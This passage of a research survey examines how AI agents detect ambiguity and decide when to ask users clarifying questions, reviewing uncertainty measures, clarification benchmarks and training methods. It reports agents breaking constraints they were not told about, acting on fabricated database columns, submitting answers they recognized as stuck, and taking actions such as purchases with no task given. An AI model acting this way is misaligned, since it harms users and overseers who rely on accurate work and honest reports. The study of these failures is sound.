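A request with several acceptable answers is not ambiguous in any of these ways. If a user asks for the name of a desert animal, any desert animal will do, so there is no need to ask which one they mean.

### Confident in one reading

Common uncertainty measures tend to get these cases the wrong way round. For *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) wrote 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set had a single right answer, one had several acceptable answers, and one lacked a detail needed to answer it. They applied 16 uncertainty measures to five models' answers.

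Questions with several acceptable answers made the models look more uncertain than they were. If a question asks for a desert animal and a model gives eight correct answers equal probability, each gets 12.5%, which looks like doubt. Ambiguous questions had the opposite effect. The models almost never asked for clarification and usually answered just one reading, with lower measured uncertainty than when they answered a clear question wrongly. A trigger based on these measures could therefore send the desert animal question to the overseer but not the ambiguous one.

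Goloburda and colleagues scored each measure by how well it picked out bad answers, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. The best score was 0.644 on clear questions with one answer and 0.453 when ambiguous questions were mixed in. For two of the models, stated confidence was the best measure on the mixed set, so some models may detect that a question is incomplete when asked how sure they are. The study did not include reasoning models, which might detect this more often.

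Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, found that uncertainty measures that work well on unambiguous questions perform close to chance on ambiguous ones. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that combining several measures does not solve the problem, but that adding a separate classifier for ambiguity improves the prediction of errors. This suggests that ambiguity needs its own detector.

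### Generating the readings

The most direct detector writes out possible readings and checks whether they lead to different actions. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, turned this into a measurement:

1. A language model writes several clarifications of the request, each of which settles the ambiguity differently. For "Who is the president of this country?", one clarification is that "this country" means the US.
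2. The answering model responds several times to the request with each clarification added.
3. The method compares the responses within each clarification and between clarifications.

The total uncertainty then splits into two parts, as it does for an ensemble, except that one model answers several clarified versions of the request. Disagreement between the answers to different versions measures ambiguity, which the user could remove by answering a question. The entropy of the answers to each version, averaged across versions, measures the doubt that would remain after the user replied, and mostly reflects gaps in the model's knowledge.

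Suppose the two senses of "old" are equally likely. Under the first, the agent always proposes deleting table A. Under the second, it proposes table B in 80% of its attempts and table C in the other 20%. The average prediction is 50% A, 40% B and 10% C, which has an entropy of 1.36 bits. The entropy is 0 under the first sense and 0.72 bits under the second, so the average is 0.36 bits. The remaining 1.00 bit is disagreement between the readings. The agent should ask the user which sense they meant to resolve that disagreement, and can deal with the other 0.36 bits by inspecting tables B and C.

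Hou and colleagues tested clarification ensembling with GPT-3.5 on 200 trivia questions from AmbigQA, which people had marked as ambiguous or not. Its AUROC for picking out the ambiguous questions was 0.717, compared with 0.549 for semantic entropy, which samples answers to the original question only, and 0.550 for asking the model whether the question was ambiguous. On instructions that the researchers had made plainly ambiguous, clarification ensembling scored 0.813.

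Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, argue that comparing a model's answers is unnecessary for detecting ambiguity and can mislead. If each reading leads to exactly one answer and no two readings share an answer, the disagreement between answers equals the entropy of the readings, so generating the answers takes extra computation but adds no information. In other cases, a model that knows little about the subject may give the same guess under every reading, which hides the ambiguity. It may also answer two wordings of the same reading differently, which makes a clear request look ambiguous.

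Their method generates clarifications of the request but no answers. It merges clarifications with the same meaning, can also ask a model how likely each reading is, and computes the entropy across the readings. They compared it with methods that use answers on trivia questions, questions about images and requests for database queries, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two open-weight models. Its average AUROC was 0.633, compared with 0.609 for the best method that used answers, and it generated 4 to 26 times fewer tokens. Its advantage was largest on database queries, the task closest to deleting records, but its AUROC there was still only 0.61 to 0.64.

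The two approaches also differ on what counts as ambiguous. Nahum and colleagues count a question about the world's tallest building as ambiguous even if the answer is the same whether one measures to the tip or to the highest occupied floor, because the difference could matter later in the conversation. For deciding when to ask a human, comparing the actions that each reading leads to seems the better test in principle, since an overseer gains little from choosing between readings that would delete the same records. This test works only if the agent knows what each reading would involve. If the agent wrongly believes that both senses of "old" cover the same records, it will not ask.

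After a detector finds an ambiguity, the agent still has to identify what is unclear. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) assigns a share of the uncertainty to each phrase in the request. It uses Shapley values, which average each phrase's contribution over all the ways of combining it with the other phrases. In the deletion example, most of the uncertainty should fall on "old", and the agent could ask about that word.

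### Comparing how models apply a rule

Developers also write long specifications of how their models should behave, and these can be ambiguous too. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for weak points by checking where models disagree. They proceeded as follows:

1. They took pairs of values, such as doing the task as told and acting in the interests of the business, and had language models write requests that set the two against each other. This produced more than 300,000 distinct scenarios.
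2. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to each request.
3. Another model scored how strongly each response favored or opposed each value, from 0 to 6.
4. The standard deviation of those scores measured the disagreement.

Most of the models disagreed with one another in more than 70,000 scenarios. To see whether disagreement indicated a fault in the rules, Zhang and colleagues had three models judge the responses of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. They reasoned that if five very different responses all break the rules, the rules are probably at fault. All five responses broke the rules in 9.7% of the scenarios with the most disagreement and 0.7% of those with the least.

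Some of these cases involved contradictory rules. The specification tells models to assume users have good intentions but also restricts risky information, so a model may break a rule whether it helps or refuses. Other cases depended on unsettled concepts, such as what counts as an "objective point of view" on charging different prices in richer and poorer regions.

The judges had trouble with the rules as well. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of responses, and overall agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the resulting curriculum because it contained nothing false. Another said that leaving out established theories breaks the rule on factual accuracy.

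He and colleagues found similar disagreement over rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Five open-weight models judged whether responses in real conversations complied with each of 56 rules. For 20 of the rules, the models were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. This is a loose standard for disagreement, because one unreliable model is enough to prevent unanimity.

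Telling all five models to interpret a rule the same way, for example narrowly, generally reduced disagreement on the five most disputed rules. This helps developers who want consistent judgments, but it could weaken a trigger based on disagreement, because models that follow the same instruction will agree even if the rule's author would have read it differently.

Models can also disagree about a clear rule because they were trained differently, so disagreement is stronger evidence that a rule should be reviewed than that it is faulty. Comparing many models on every request would be expensive. The method is probably most useful before release, when developers can still rewrite a rule and avoid thousands of later questions about it.

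### Readings that no model generates

Each of these methods depends on some model producing the reading the user intended. Suppose the company's staff use "old" for a system they inherited in a merger, and the user wants to delete the test records from that system. If no file mentions this usage, no model is likely to list it. Every clarification will concern age or releases, and if those two readings select the same records, the measured disagreement will be 0.

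When Hou and colleagues replaced the generated clarifications with ones written by human annotators, the AUROC on AmbigQA rose from 0.717 to 0.898. Some of that gap may come from false readings the model invented, but many of the ambiguities in AmbigQA are hard to see without reading one or more Wikipedia pages. Newer models have not obviously closed the gap. In Nahum and colleagues' tests, the same method scored 0.720 on AmbigQA with Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the two studies used different samples and prompts.

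Using several models helps only if at least one of them produces the missing reading. In one of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, a user asked for an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, and all the OpenAI models refused. The refusals fit the specification's emphasis on factual accuracy, but Zhang and colleagues argue that they conflict with its principle that models should present views from across the spectrum of opinion. Because the models agreed, a trigger based on disagreement would have missed this conflict.

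An agent can search for how people at the company use a word before it generates clarifications, and so find some readings it would otherwise miss. Its questions can also allow answers it did not list, but this helps only after something else has prompted the agent to ask.

### Deciding whether to ask

When a request has two readings, whether the agent should ask which one is meant depends on how likely each is and how much worse a wrong guess is than a question. Suppose a wrong guess carries a penalty of 10 and a question a penalty of 2. If the agent gives the likelier reading a probability of 70%, guessing that reading carries an average penalty of 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the agent should ask. At 85%, the average penalty is only 0.15 × 10 = 1.5, so it should guess. The break-even point is 80%. This is Chow's rule again, with the chance of misreading the user in place of the chance of error.

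Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, give the general form. If *U*(*y*) is the value of outcome *y* to the user, the value of a question is

*V* = E[max<sub>y</sub> E(*U*(*y*) | answer)] − max<sub>y</sub> E(*U*(*y*)).

The first term is the best result the agent can expect after hearing the answer, and the second is the best it can expect without asking. In the example, the expected loss is 0 after the answer and 3 without it, so the question is worth 3.

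Readings that the agent missed can change the result of this calculation. If the agent assigns 85% and 15% to two readings, but there is a 10% chance that the user means something else entirely, the more likely reading has a probability of only 0.9 × 0.85 = 76.5%. The expected loss from guessing is then 2.35, and the agent should have asked.

It also assumes that the user can answer. If the user can do so with probability *a*, and the agent otherwise has to guess, the expected loss from asking when the readings are split 70/30 is 2 + (1 − *a*) × 3. This is less than the expected loss of 3 from guessing without asking only if *a* is above two-thirds.

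The less likely reading can be the better guess when wrongly acting on the likelier one would do more harm. Suppose acting on the likelier reading would delete more records, and doing so by mistake counts as a loss of 10. If the narrower reading is wrong, the user just asks for the remaining deletions, which counts as a loss of 1. The narrower reading has a 0.7 chance of being wrong, so acting on it has an expected loss of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, which is lower than the loss from asking.

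### Learning which questions are worth asking

Two systems from 2026 learn to choose valuable questions. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) built CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters that questions the user before a coding agent starts work. They first studied 112 badly underspecified bug reports and found six kinds of missing information:

- what error occurs
- what should happen instead
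- how to carry out the fix
- outside documents that the report relies on
- steps to reproduce the problem
- software versions and settings

They then removed some of this information from other reports, and the agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Error details seemed to matter most, although the sample was too small to establish the order of importance.

The training reward for CLARITI gives equal weight to four criteria. The questions should seek information that isn't already in the report, be specific to that report, concern the kinds of information that matter most, and be ones the user could answer. A user can share an error message, for example, but probably doesn't know the order in which a program's internal components run.

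The researchers tested CLARITI on 250 reports, with GPT-5 playing the user and answering from the full version of each report.

| Source of questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Full report, no questions needed | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI solved only three more tasks than GPT-5, so its main advantage is that it needed 41% fewer questions. The full report contained the answer to only about 37% of either model's questions. Without the reward for answerable questions, CLARITI solved just 24.4% of tasks. Vijayvargiya and colleagues infer that unanswerable questions do harm by filling the agent's context with useless material. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 nano solved 29.6% even though its questions were answerable about as often as that version's.

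Pranav M R and colleagues trained another model of the same size, Qwen3-8B, to ask users about the images they want it to generate. They started from very detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details from each, and rewarded the model for the share of hidden details it recovered by questioning a simulated user. When the model could ask one question per hidden detail, training raised this share from 27.7% to 78.2%. When it could not ask anything, training made no real difference (14.8% before and 13.6% after), so the improvement came from better questions rather than better guesses.

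The improvement carried over to people. In a study, 76 participants each tried to reproduce a photograph by describing it and answering the model's questions for as long as they liked. They answered 2.81 questions per round with the trained model and 4.90 with the untrained one, and the trained model's images were closer to the photographs. Its rounds were also shorter, at 440 seconds compared with 534, although the questions and answers were longer.

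Neither system has been shown to judge correctly when to ask. Every report in CLARITI's test lacked information, so the test does not measure how often the system would question a user whose report was complete. In one case, CLARITI asked nothing where GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions, but Vijayvargiya and colleagues regard this as a by-product of the reward. In the photograph study, the model asked a question every turn until the participant stopped it. In tests with simulated users, Pranav M R and colleagues let the trained models decide when to stop. The models usually stopped too early, and the share of hidden details they recovered fell by 7 to 13 percentage points. Training had fixed the number of questions, so it had not covered this decision.

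The rewards also do not measure harm to anyone else. CLARITI learns to seek information that helps a program pass its tests, and the image model learns to recover details the user has in mind. Neither reward would teach an agent to ask whether another firm uses the test records.

### A question or a stated assumption

An agent can also act on one reading and tell the user which one it chose. Researchers disagree about when that is good enough. Goloburda and colleagues counted a response to an ambiguous question as correct only if it asked for clarification, which suits questions that nobody could answer as written. Vijayvargiya and colleagues judge questions by whether they help to complete the task, and prefer silence to a useless question. Pranav M R and colleagues see a further benefit in asking, which is that users get to make decisions the assistant would otherwise make for them, though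 they accept that users may want to leave some decisions to the assistant.

Part of this disagreement is about values, since a user may care about choosing a picture's style even if any style would do. The rest depends on whether the user will notice a wrong assumption in time to correct it. In the 70/30 case, suppose the user notices half of the wrong guesses, and that a wrong guess carries a loss of 2 if it is noticed and reversed and 10 if it is not. Stating the assumption then has an expected loss of 0.3 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10) = 1.8, slightly less than asking the question. If the action is a deletion with no backup, noticing the mistake afterwards does not help, so the expected loss is still 3 and the agent should ask first.

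Stating an assumption also works poorly when instructions contradict each other. The user who ordered the deletion may be happy to read that the agent ignored the rule about unpaid invoices, but may have no authority to waive it. The agent should ask whoever is responsible for the rule whether it can be waived, and wait for the answer before deleting anything.

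## Whether AI agents ask when they should

An agent that notices a gap in its instructions still has to ask about it, and developers both encourage and discourage asking. Anthropic reports that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and encourages other developers to do the same. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Antigravity all come with a tool for asking the user a question. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) found that these three agents seldom used their question tools, partly because some harnesses (the software that supplies a model's tools and standing instructions) strongly discourage or prevent questions once planning is over. Anthropic's training of Claude Mythos 5 also penalized unnecessary clarifying questions. An agent that doesn't ask may therefore have noticed nothing, or its training or harness may have discouraged it from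 asking.

### What usage data can show

Claude Code seems to ask more often when it has more reason to. In Anthropic's data from 500,000 sessions, it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. As tasks became more complex, its own stops also increased faster than users' interruptions. Anthropic reads this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty.

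A count of questions is weak evidence of good timing, though. Complex tasks usually take more steps, so an agent with the same small chance of asking at every step would also ask more questions on them. Anthropic adds that product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude drafts a plan before it changes anything, may affect the numbers.

The data also leave out the questions that Claude should have asked but didn't. Users' reasons for interrupting Claude give some indication of these. The most common reason, at 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. A question from Claude might have prevented some of those interruptions, but the data do not show how many.

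To measure whether an agent asks when it should, someone has to know what its instructions left out, so researchers take complete tasks and remove information from them. Counting the questions in a usage log isn't enough. Suppose the instructions for a task have four gaps. An agent that asks about all four has a recall of 100%. An agent that asks about four things it could have looked up, then guesses at the gaps, has a recall of 0, but the log shows four questions for both.

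### HiL-Bench

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, from the data company Scale AI, has 300 tasks with 1,131 planted gaps, or just under four per task. Half of the tasks are software changes and half are database queries. In 42% of the gaps, a necessary value is missing; in 36%, the request can be read in several ways; and in 22%, two instructions conflict. One query is for the number of "quick pit stops" but doesn't define "quick". Another is about schools in northern California but names schools in southern California.

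The annotators chose gaps that an agent could not fill by guessing or by searching the files. They ruled out values with a common default, such as three retries, because an experienced developer would guess them. They kept a task only if models almost always failed it without asking and at least one model usually solved it when given all the missing information.

The agent has a tool called ask_human. Behind it, a language model compares each question with the list of gaps. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the missing fact, and otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Recall here counts the gaps that the agent resolves by asking, and precision is the share of its questions that target a gap. The benchmark combines them in one score,

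Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is low if either of them is low. An agent that finds 80% of the gaps by asking 50 questions, of which 8% are relevant, scores only 14.5%.

The table gives results for four models from early 2026. A task counts as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

| Tasks and model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
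|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database: GPT-5.3 Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| Database: GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Database: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Database: Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Software: GPT-5.3 Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| Software: GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Software: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
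| Software: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

These models solved most tasks when they had all the information. When they had to ask for it, they solved 5% to 39% of the database tasks and 1% to 9% of the software tasks.

The fall in success looks worse than the recall would suggest because a single missed gap fails the whole task. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in database tasks. If it found each of four gaps independently with that probability, it would find all four in 14% of attempts. Given three attempts, it would succeed at least once 36% of the time, which is close to its actual success rate of 39%. By the same arithmetic, it would need a recall of about 86% to solve 90% of the tasks.

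Claude's results also show that asking more questions is different from asking at the right moments. It asked about as many questions per database task (4.5) as per software task (4.7). More than half of its questions in database tasks were about an actual gap, compared with only about a quarter in software tasks, where it also found a much smaller share of the gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task but found slightly fewer gaps than Claude. *HiL-Bench* suggests that models fill gaps in software tasks with a confident best guess because they know so much about general programming practice. Database queries depend more on a company's own definitions, so a missing one is easier to notice.

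Many of the gaps become apparent only during the work. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given only the description of a database task, without access to the database or its documentation, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. It still found more of the contradictions, which often appear in the task description itself. An agent that asks all its questions before starting would therefore miss most of these gaps.

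The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models reasoned from false beliefs and rarely noticed that anything was missing. In one case, GPT-5.4 built its query on a column called "economic_resilience" even though it had documentation stating that the column did not exist in the live database. Claude sometimes recognized that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. With the question tool available, this accounted for 40% of the database failures in which it pursued the wrong objective or made something up, but that is only eight of 20 cases.

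### Changing the instructions

Those tests used a research harness. Trinh and colleagues also ran the same kind of tasks in commercial agents. With the default settings, Codex running GPT-5.5 solved 7% of the tasks, and Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 solved 3%. The researchers then added written guidance on when and how to ask, and a second question tool. The best version of this guidance raised Codex to 53% but Claude Code only to 15%.

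The two agents responded to different wording. When the instructions said that Codex must ask questions or fail the task, its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7. The same instructions raised Claude Code's average by only 0.9, and it solved 12% of the tasks. Claude Code had usually not asked because it inferred answers from the existing code, and it responded more to a rule against doing that.

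Codex's improvement suggests that the model could already find many of the gaps but did not use this ability in its default setup. A low score therefore does not prove that an agent's model cannot recognize gaps. However, an instruction to ask suits a test in which every task has gaps. On a complete task, it could lead to needless questions, and the rule against inference would make an agent ask about details it could infer from the code. Trinh and colleagues found that recall remained the weak point in every agent, even with the added guidance.

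### Gaps that do not stop the work

An agent that can't finish a task without a missing fact has a reason to ask for it, but with other gaps the agent can finish the task in a harmful way. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared these two kinds of gap. It used 48 tasks, each with a complete version and six incomplete versions that left the goal, the context or the constraints either vague or missing. Five models in four harnesses attempted every version three times, giving 20,160 runs. *AM-BENCH* recorded separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it obeyed the constraints in the complete version, including any it had not seen.

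An unclear goal lowered the share of finished tasks by 57.2 percentage points, and some of the agents that did not finish had stopped to ask for information. Unclear context mainly made agents use more tokens, an average of 66,600 extra per run, perhaps because they spent longer searching for the right source. Unclear constraints lowered the share of finished tasks by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that obeyed the constraints fell by 73.0 points. To make the constraints unclear in one scheduling task, the researchers removed the rule against accessing protected material.

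Breaking a rule does the same harm whether or not anyone told the agent about it, though it is harsh to blame an agent that wasn't told. Nothing in the task makes the agent pause. If it deleted the shared test records, for example, the command would run and the task would look complete.

Agents got no replies to their questions in these runs, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much replies would have helped. Let *C* be 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 if it didn't, *J* be 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if not, and *F* be the same agent's average success on the complete version of the task. The estimated gain is the average of

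*C* × (*F* − *J*).

Runs in which the agent asked no question add nothing to the estimate. It suggests that replies would have let agents finish a fair amount of the work they left undone, but would not have prevented most of the constraint violations. The same agents mostly obeyed the constraints when they could read them, so they must rarely have asked questions in the runs where they broke the constraints. How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model, which is consistent with the results for Codex and Claude Code.

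Research reports can hide missing information in a similar way. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents that search the web and write long answers with sources. The researchers removed details such as the period or population from research questions, then scored the answers against the original questions. Removing all such details lowered scores by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and the set of questions. Where the researchers checked citations, they found no significant change in how often the cited sources supported the claims.

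One question was about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for patients who bleed after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsillectomy, the answer shifted towards bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A reader who checked the sources would have found little wrong with the answer, and could have caught the problem only by noticing that it addressed a different question.

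The agents seldom asked for the missing details. When questions lacked all of these details, GPT-5.4 asked in 13% to 18% of runs and the other two agents in at most 2%. The agents usually gave no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did notice, they mostly stated an assumption and carried on, and in three of the four types of incomplete question, those answers lost more quality than answers from agents that had noticed nothing. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents notice the more serious gaps, which are also harder to fill by assumption. The agents weren't told to expect incomplete questions, so these figures describe their default behavior. They might ask more often if told to.

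### Acting without a task

In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case of missing information by removing the instruction. They collected moments from the middle of tasks in a simulated household, science laboratory and online shop. They replaced the task description with "xxxx" and left the record of earlier actions, the current observation and the list of possible actions unchanged. The prompt explicitly allowed the model to reply with a question instead of an action.

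GPT-5.6-Sol acted without asking what the task was in 81.3% of its responses in the household, 36.7% in the laboratory and 94.6% in the shop. The other four models also did this, most of them more often. Whether a model acted depended on whether there was an obvious next step. In the household, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7% of responses when there was one, such as putting down an object it had just carried to a shelf, and in 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or a destination. In the shop, the obvious next step could be to buy the product.

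No user would type "xxxx", and the earlier actions give some idea of the goal, even though the researchers checked that they did not reveal it. Still, a half-finished order is a poor basis for deciding that somebody wants to pay for it. Long routines may carry the same risk. When an agent has listed the test records, matched them against a pattern and written the delete command, the obvious next step is to run it, but this is also the last moment when a question could prevent the harm.

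Liu and colleagues trace the problem to fine-tuning on recorded examples of agents at work. A model can often predict the recorded action from the situation alone, so training does little to make it use the task description. As they fine-tuned seven models, attention to the task description fell and attention to the current observation rose. Attention is only indirect evidence of what a model relies on, so they also replaced the tasks with new ones for which the recorded action was wrong. In most settings, models repeated the wrong action more often the longer they had trained. One model correctly restated that two phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

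They also tried a training penalty that applies when a response becomes less dependent on the task than it was before fine-tuning. For Qwen3-8B, the penalty raised average success on unfamiliar tasks from 42.5% to 47.6%. This is evidence that developers can make an agent follow its task more closely, but doing so may not necessarily make it ask when the task is missing.

### What agents believe a question costs

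Under Chow's rule, an agent should ask less often when questions are more of a burden. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent does this in *LHAW*. They removed one or two pieces of information from tasks that require several online tools, and let Claude Sonnet 4.5 put questions to a simulated user. Between tests they changed only what the prompt said about that user. The table shows the average increase in the share of intermediate goals the agent reached, compared with when it could not ask.

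| What the prompt said about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Waiting to answer questions | 266 | 25.6 points |
| Busy with other tasks but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Busy executive, not to be disturbed over details | 124 | 16.7 points |

Claude adjusted in the right direction, and the extra questions brought diminishing returns. Going from 124 to 186 questions added 6.6 points, but going from 186 to 266 added only 2.3. The prompt about the executive still included an instruction to interrupt if Claude would otherwise get a fact wrong, so the lower gain suggests that Claude dropped some questions it needed along with unnecessary ones.

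In the same study, models differed widely in how often they asked questions. On software tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs, and asking raised its success rate from 69% to 91%. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs and gained nothing, although it already solved 79% of the tasks without help. On tasks with online tools, GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of runs and gained 32 points. Claude Opus 4.5 asked in 73% and gained 31 points, so an overseer would get nearly the same benefit from it with fewer interruptions.

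Pu and colleagues also found that replacing a detail with vague words can be worse than deleting it. Agents given a phrase like "the file" often picked a file confidently, but they were more likely to notice the gap when the sentence didn't mention a file at all. The word "old" in "delete the old test records" is vague in the same way.

### Training agents to ask

*HiL-Bench* includes an experiment in teaching this skill by reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on 120 tasks and tested it on 30 others, separately for database and software work. The model gained 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of each task, it also received points equal to the share of gaps it had found, up to one point for finding them all.

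Recall, precision and the share of tasks solved all improved. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions in software tasks, and vice versa. The researchers conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve by itself, rather than learning rules of thumb for one kind of work.

The reward implies a threshold for asking, much as Chow's rule does. In a task with four gaps, each gap found adds 0.25 to the final reward. A question with probability *p* of hitting a new gap is therefore worth

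0.3*p* − 0.1(1 − *p*) + 0.25*p* = 0.65*p* − 0.1,

which is positive when *p* is above about 15%. The training thus favors a question even if it is five times as likely to be useless as useful. That threshold is too low for small, frequent choices, but developers can raise it easily. A penalty of 0.5 for each useless question would bring it to about 48%.

The transfer between domains may have a simpler explanation. Both kinds of task came with the same question tool and always contained gaps, so the model may partly have learned that there is always something to ask about. As with CLARITI, testing the model on tasks without gaps would help to settle this.

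### Results for newer models

Models released later in 2026 do far better. On the *HiL-Bench* leaderboard in early December, Meta's Muse Wonder scored 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 77.3%, GPT-6 Astra 65.3% and Gemini 4 Argon 62.0%, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.3% and GPT-5.3 Codex 4.3%. The score appears to be the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. Opus 4.6 scored about 24% when the benchmark came out, so the tasks or the setup have probably changed, and the new scores are not comparable with the earlier table. Still, under the current rules, Fable 5.2 solved about twice as many tasks as Opus 4.6. The benchmark's original finding, that every frontier model loses most of its ability when it has to ask, no longer holds.

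Coding skill alone does not explain which agents do well on *HiL-Bench*. Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* rank GPT-6 Astra first in a test of restructuring code but 14 points behind Muse Wonder on *HiL-Bench*. Agents also still do worse when information is missing. The best agents solve about 99% of the fully specified tasks in a newer version of the benchmark that supplied *HiL-Bench*'s software tasks, though those agents ran in different harnesses.

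An agent working on a live system does not get three attempts. A model that solves 80% of tasks within three attempts may solve anywhere from about 41% to 80% on the first. The rate is about 41% if every task is equally hard for the model and each attempt succeeds or fails by chance, and 80% if the model always solves the same tasks and always fails the rest.

The cause of the improvement is also unclear. Scale AI has published 200 of the 300 tasks and its recipe for the training reward, so developers could have trained on similar tasks. If they did, better scores would show that models have learned to find the kinds of gaps the annotators planted, but it would take other tests to show whether models also ask about naturally occurring gaps.

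### How far planted gaps exaggerate the problem

These benchmarks are open to the objection that they select tasks on which agents will fail. *HiL-Bench* discards any gap in the instructions that an agent could fill with a sensible guess, puts three to five of the remaining gaps in every task, and fails an agent that misses any of them. Ordinary instructions also leave things out, but a competent reader can fill many of those gaps. Pu and colleagues deliberately kept some harmless gaps. In 70 of their 285 incomplete tasks, agents had reliably worked out the missing information themselves, so asking about it would only waste the user's time.

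The scoring is also strict. The *HiL-Bench* tool rejects questions that are too broad and fills at most one gap per question. An agent that sensibly combined two questions would therefore get only half the credit, although a human colleague would probably answer both.

The tests also make asking easier than it is in practice. The agent knows from its prompt that a knowledgeable person is available, and the replies are immediate and always correct. Each gap has exactly one right answer, already written down. None of these conditions is guaranteed with real users.

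There is evidence that people leave out important information. Wen and colleagues asked three junior researchers to use a research agent for two weeks and to rewrite any question that did not get a satisfactory answer. In 176 of 203 cases (87%), the final question contained information that was missing from the first. This suggests that missing information is often part of the reason an answer disappoints. The study counted only questions that had already failed, so the 87% figure does not apply to all questions. The incomplete questions that Wen and colleagues wrote for their experiment also resembled the real ones. A language model asked to pick out the artificial question in each pair was right only 54% to 58% of the time.

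The objection therefore applies mostly to the success rates. They come from tasks in which a guess almost always fails, so they don't measure how often everyday tasks go wrong because an agent didn't ask. Recall depends less on how many gaps each task has, and comparisons between agents on the same tasks are even more reliable. Precision is probably higher in these tests than it would be in daily use, where many tasks have no gap worth asking about and any question on those tasks is a false alarm.

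A company can also measure recall in its own work without planting anything, by extending its random checks of confident actions to finished tasks in which the agent asked nothing. Reviewers would have to check more than whether the task was finished, because most of the runs in *AM-BENCH* that broke an unstated constraint had still finished the task.

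## What can be guaranteed about asking for help

Tests with planted gaps measure how often an agent asks for help, but only on tasks that researchers thought of. To cover cases nobody anticipated, some researchers have tried to prove that an agent will ask in time. Several premises of these proofs come close to assuming that the agent can already tell which cases are new.

### Knowing what it knows

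Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, set a very strict standard. A learner receives inputs one at a time, in an order that an adversary may choose. For each input it must either give an answer or say "I don't know", in which case it sees the true answer, possibly with some noise. The learner meets the standard if:

- with probability at least 1 − *δ*, every answer it gives during the whole run is within *ε* of the truth
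- the number of times it says "I don't know" stays below a fixed limit, however long the run lasts

In one simple method, the learner keeps a list of every rule that could be true. It answers when all the remaining rules agree, and otherwise outputs "I don't know" and is given the true answer. That answer eliminates at least one rule, so a learner that starts with *N* rules asks at most *N* − 1 times.

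Li, Littman and Walsh give the example of a bar where a fight breaks out whenever one customer, the instigator, is there without another, the peacemaker. Ten customers can form 1,024 different groups, but there are only 90 ways to assign the two roles. The learner therefore needs at most 89 questions before it can predict whether any given evening will end in a fight.

Other kinds of rule take far more questions to learn. Suppose a deletion is allowed only if several conditions all hold, and the agent does not know which of *n* possible conditions are required. An agent that answers "no" whenever it is unsure makes at most *n* + 1 mistakes. An agent that must never be wrong may need on the order of 2<sup>*n*/2</sup> questions, or about a million for 40 possible conditions. If a wrong "no" only leaves some records in place, refusing by default is much better than asking, provided that someone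 corrects the agent's mistakes.

The standard also assumes that the true rule is on the learner's list. Suppose every rule on the agent's list depends on a record's age or on the last software release. Once the remaining rules agree, the agent won't ask before deleting the records shared with another firm. Only an answer that contradicts every remaining rule could show that the list is incomplete, and the agent gets answers only when it asks. Li, Littman and Walsh left this case as an open problem.

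### Assuming the worst

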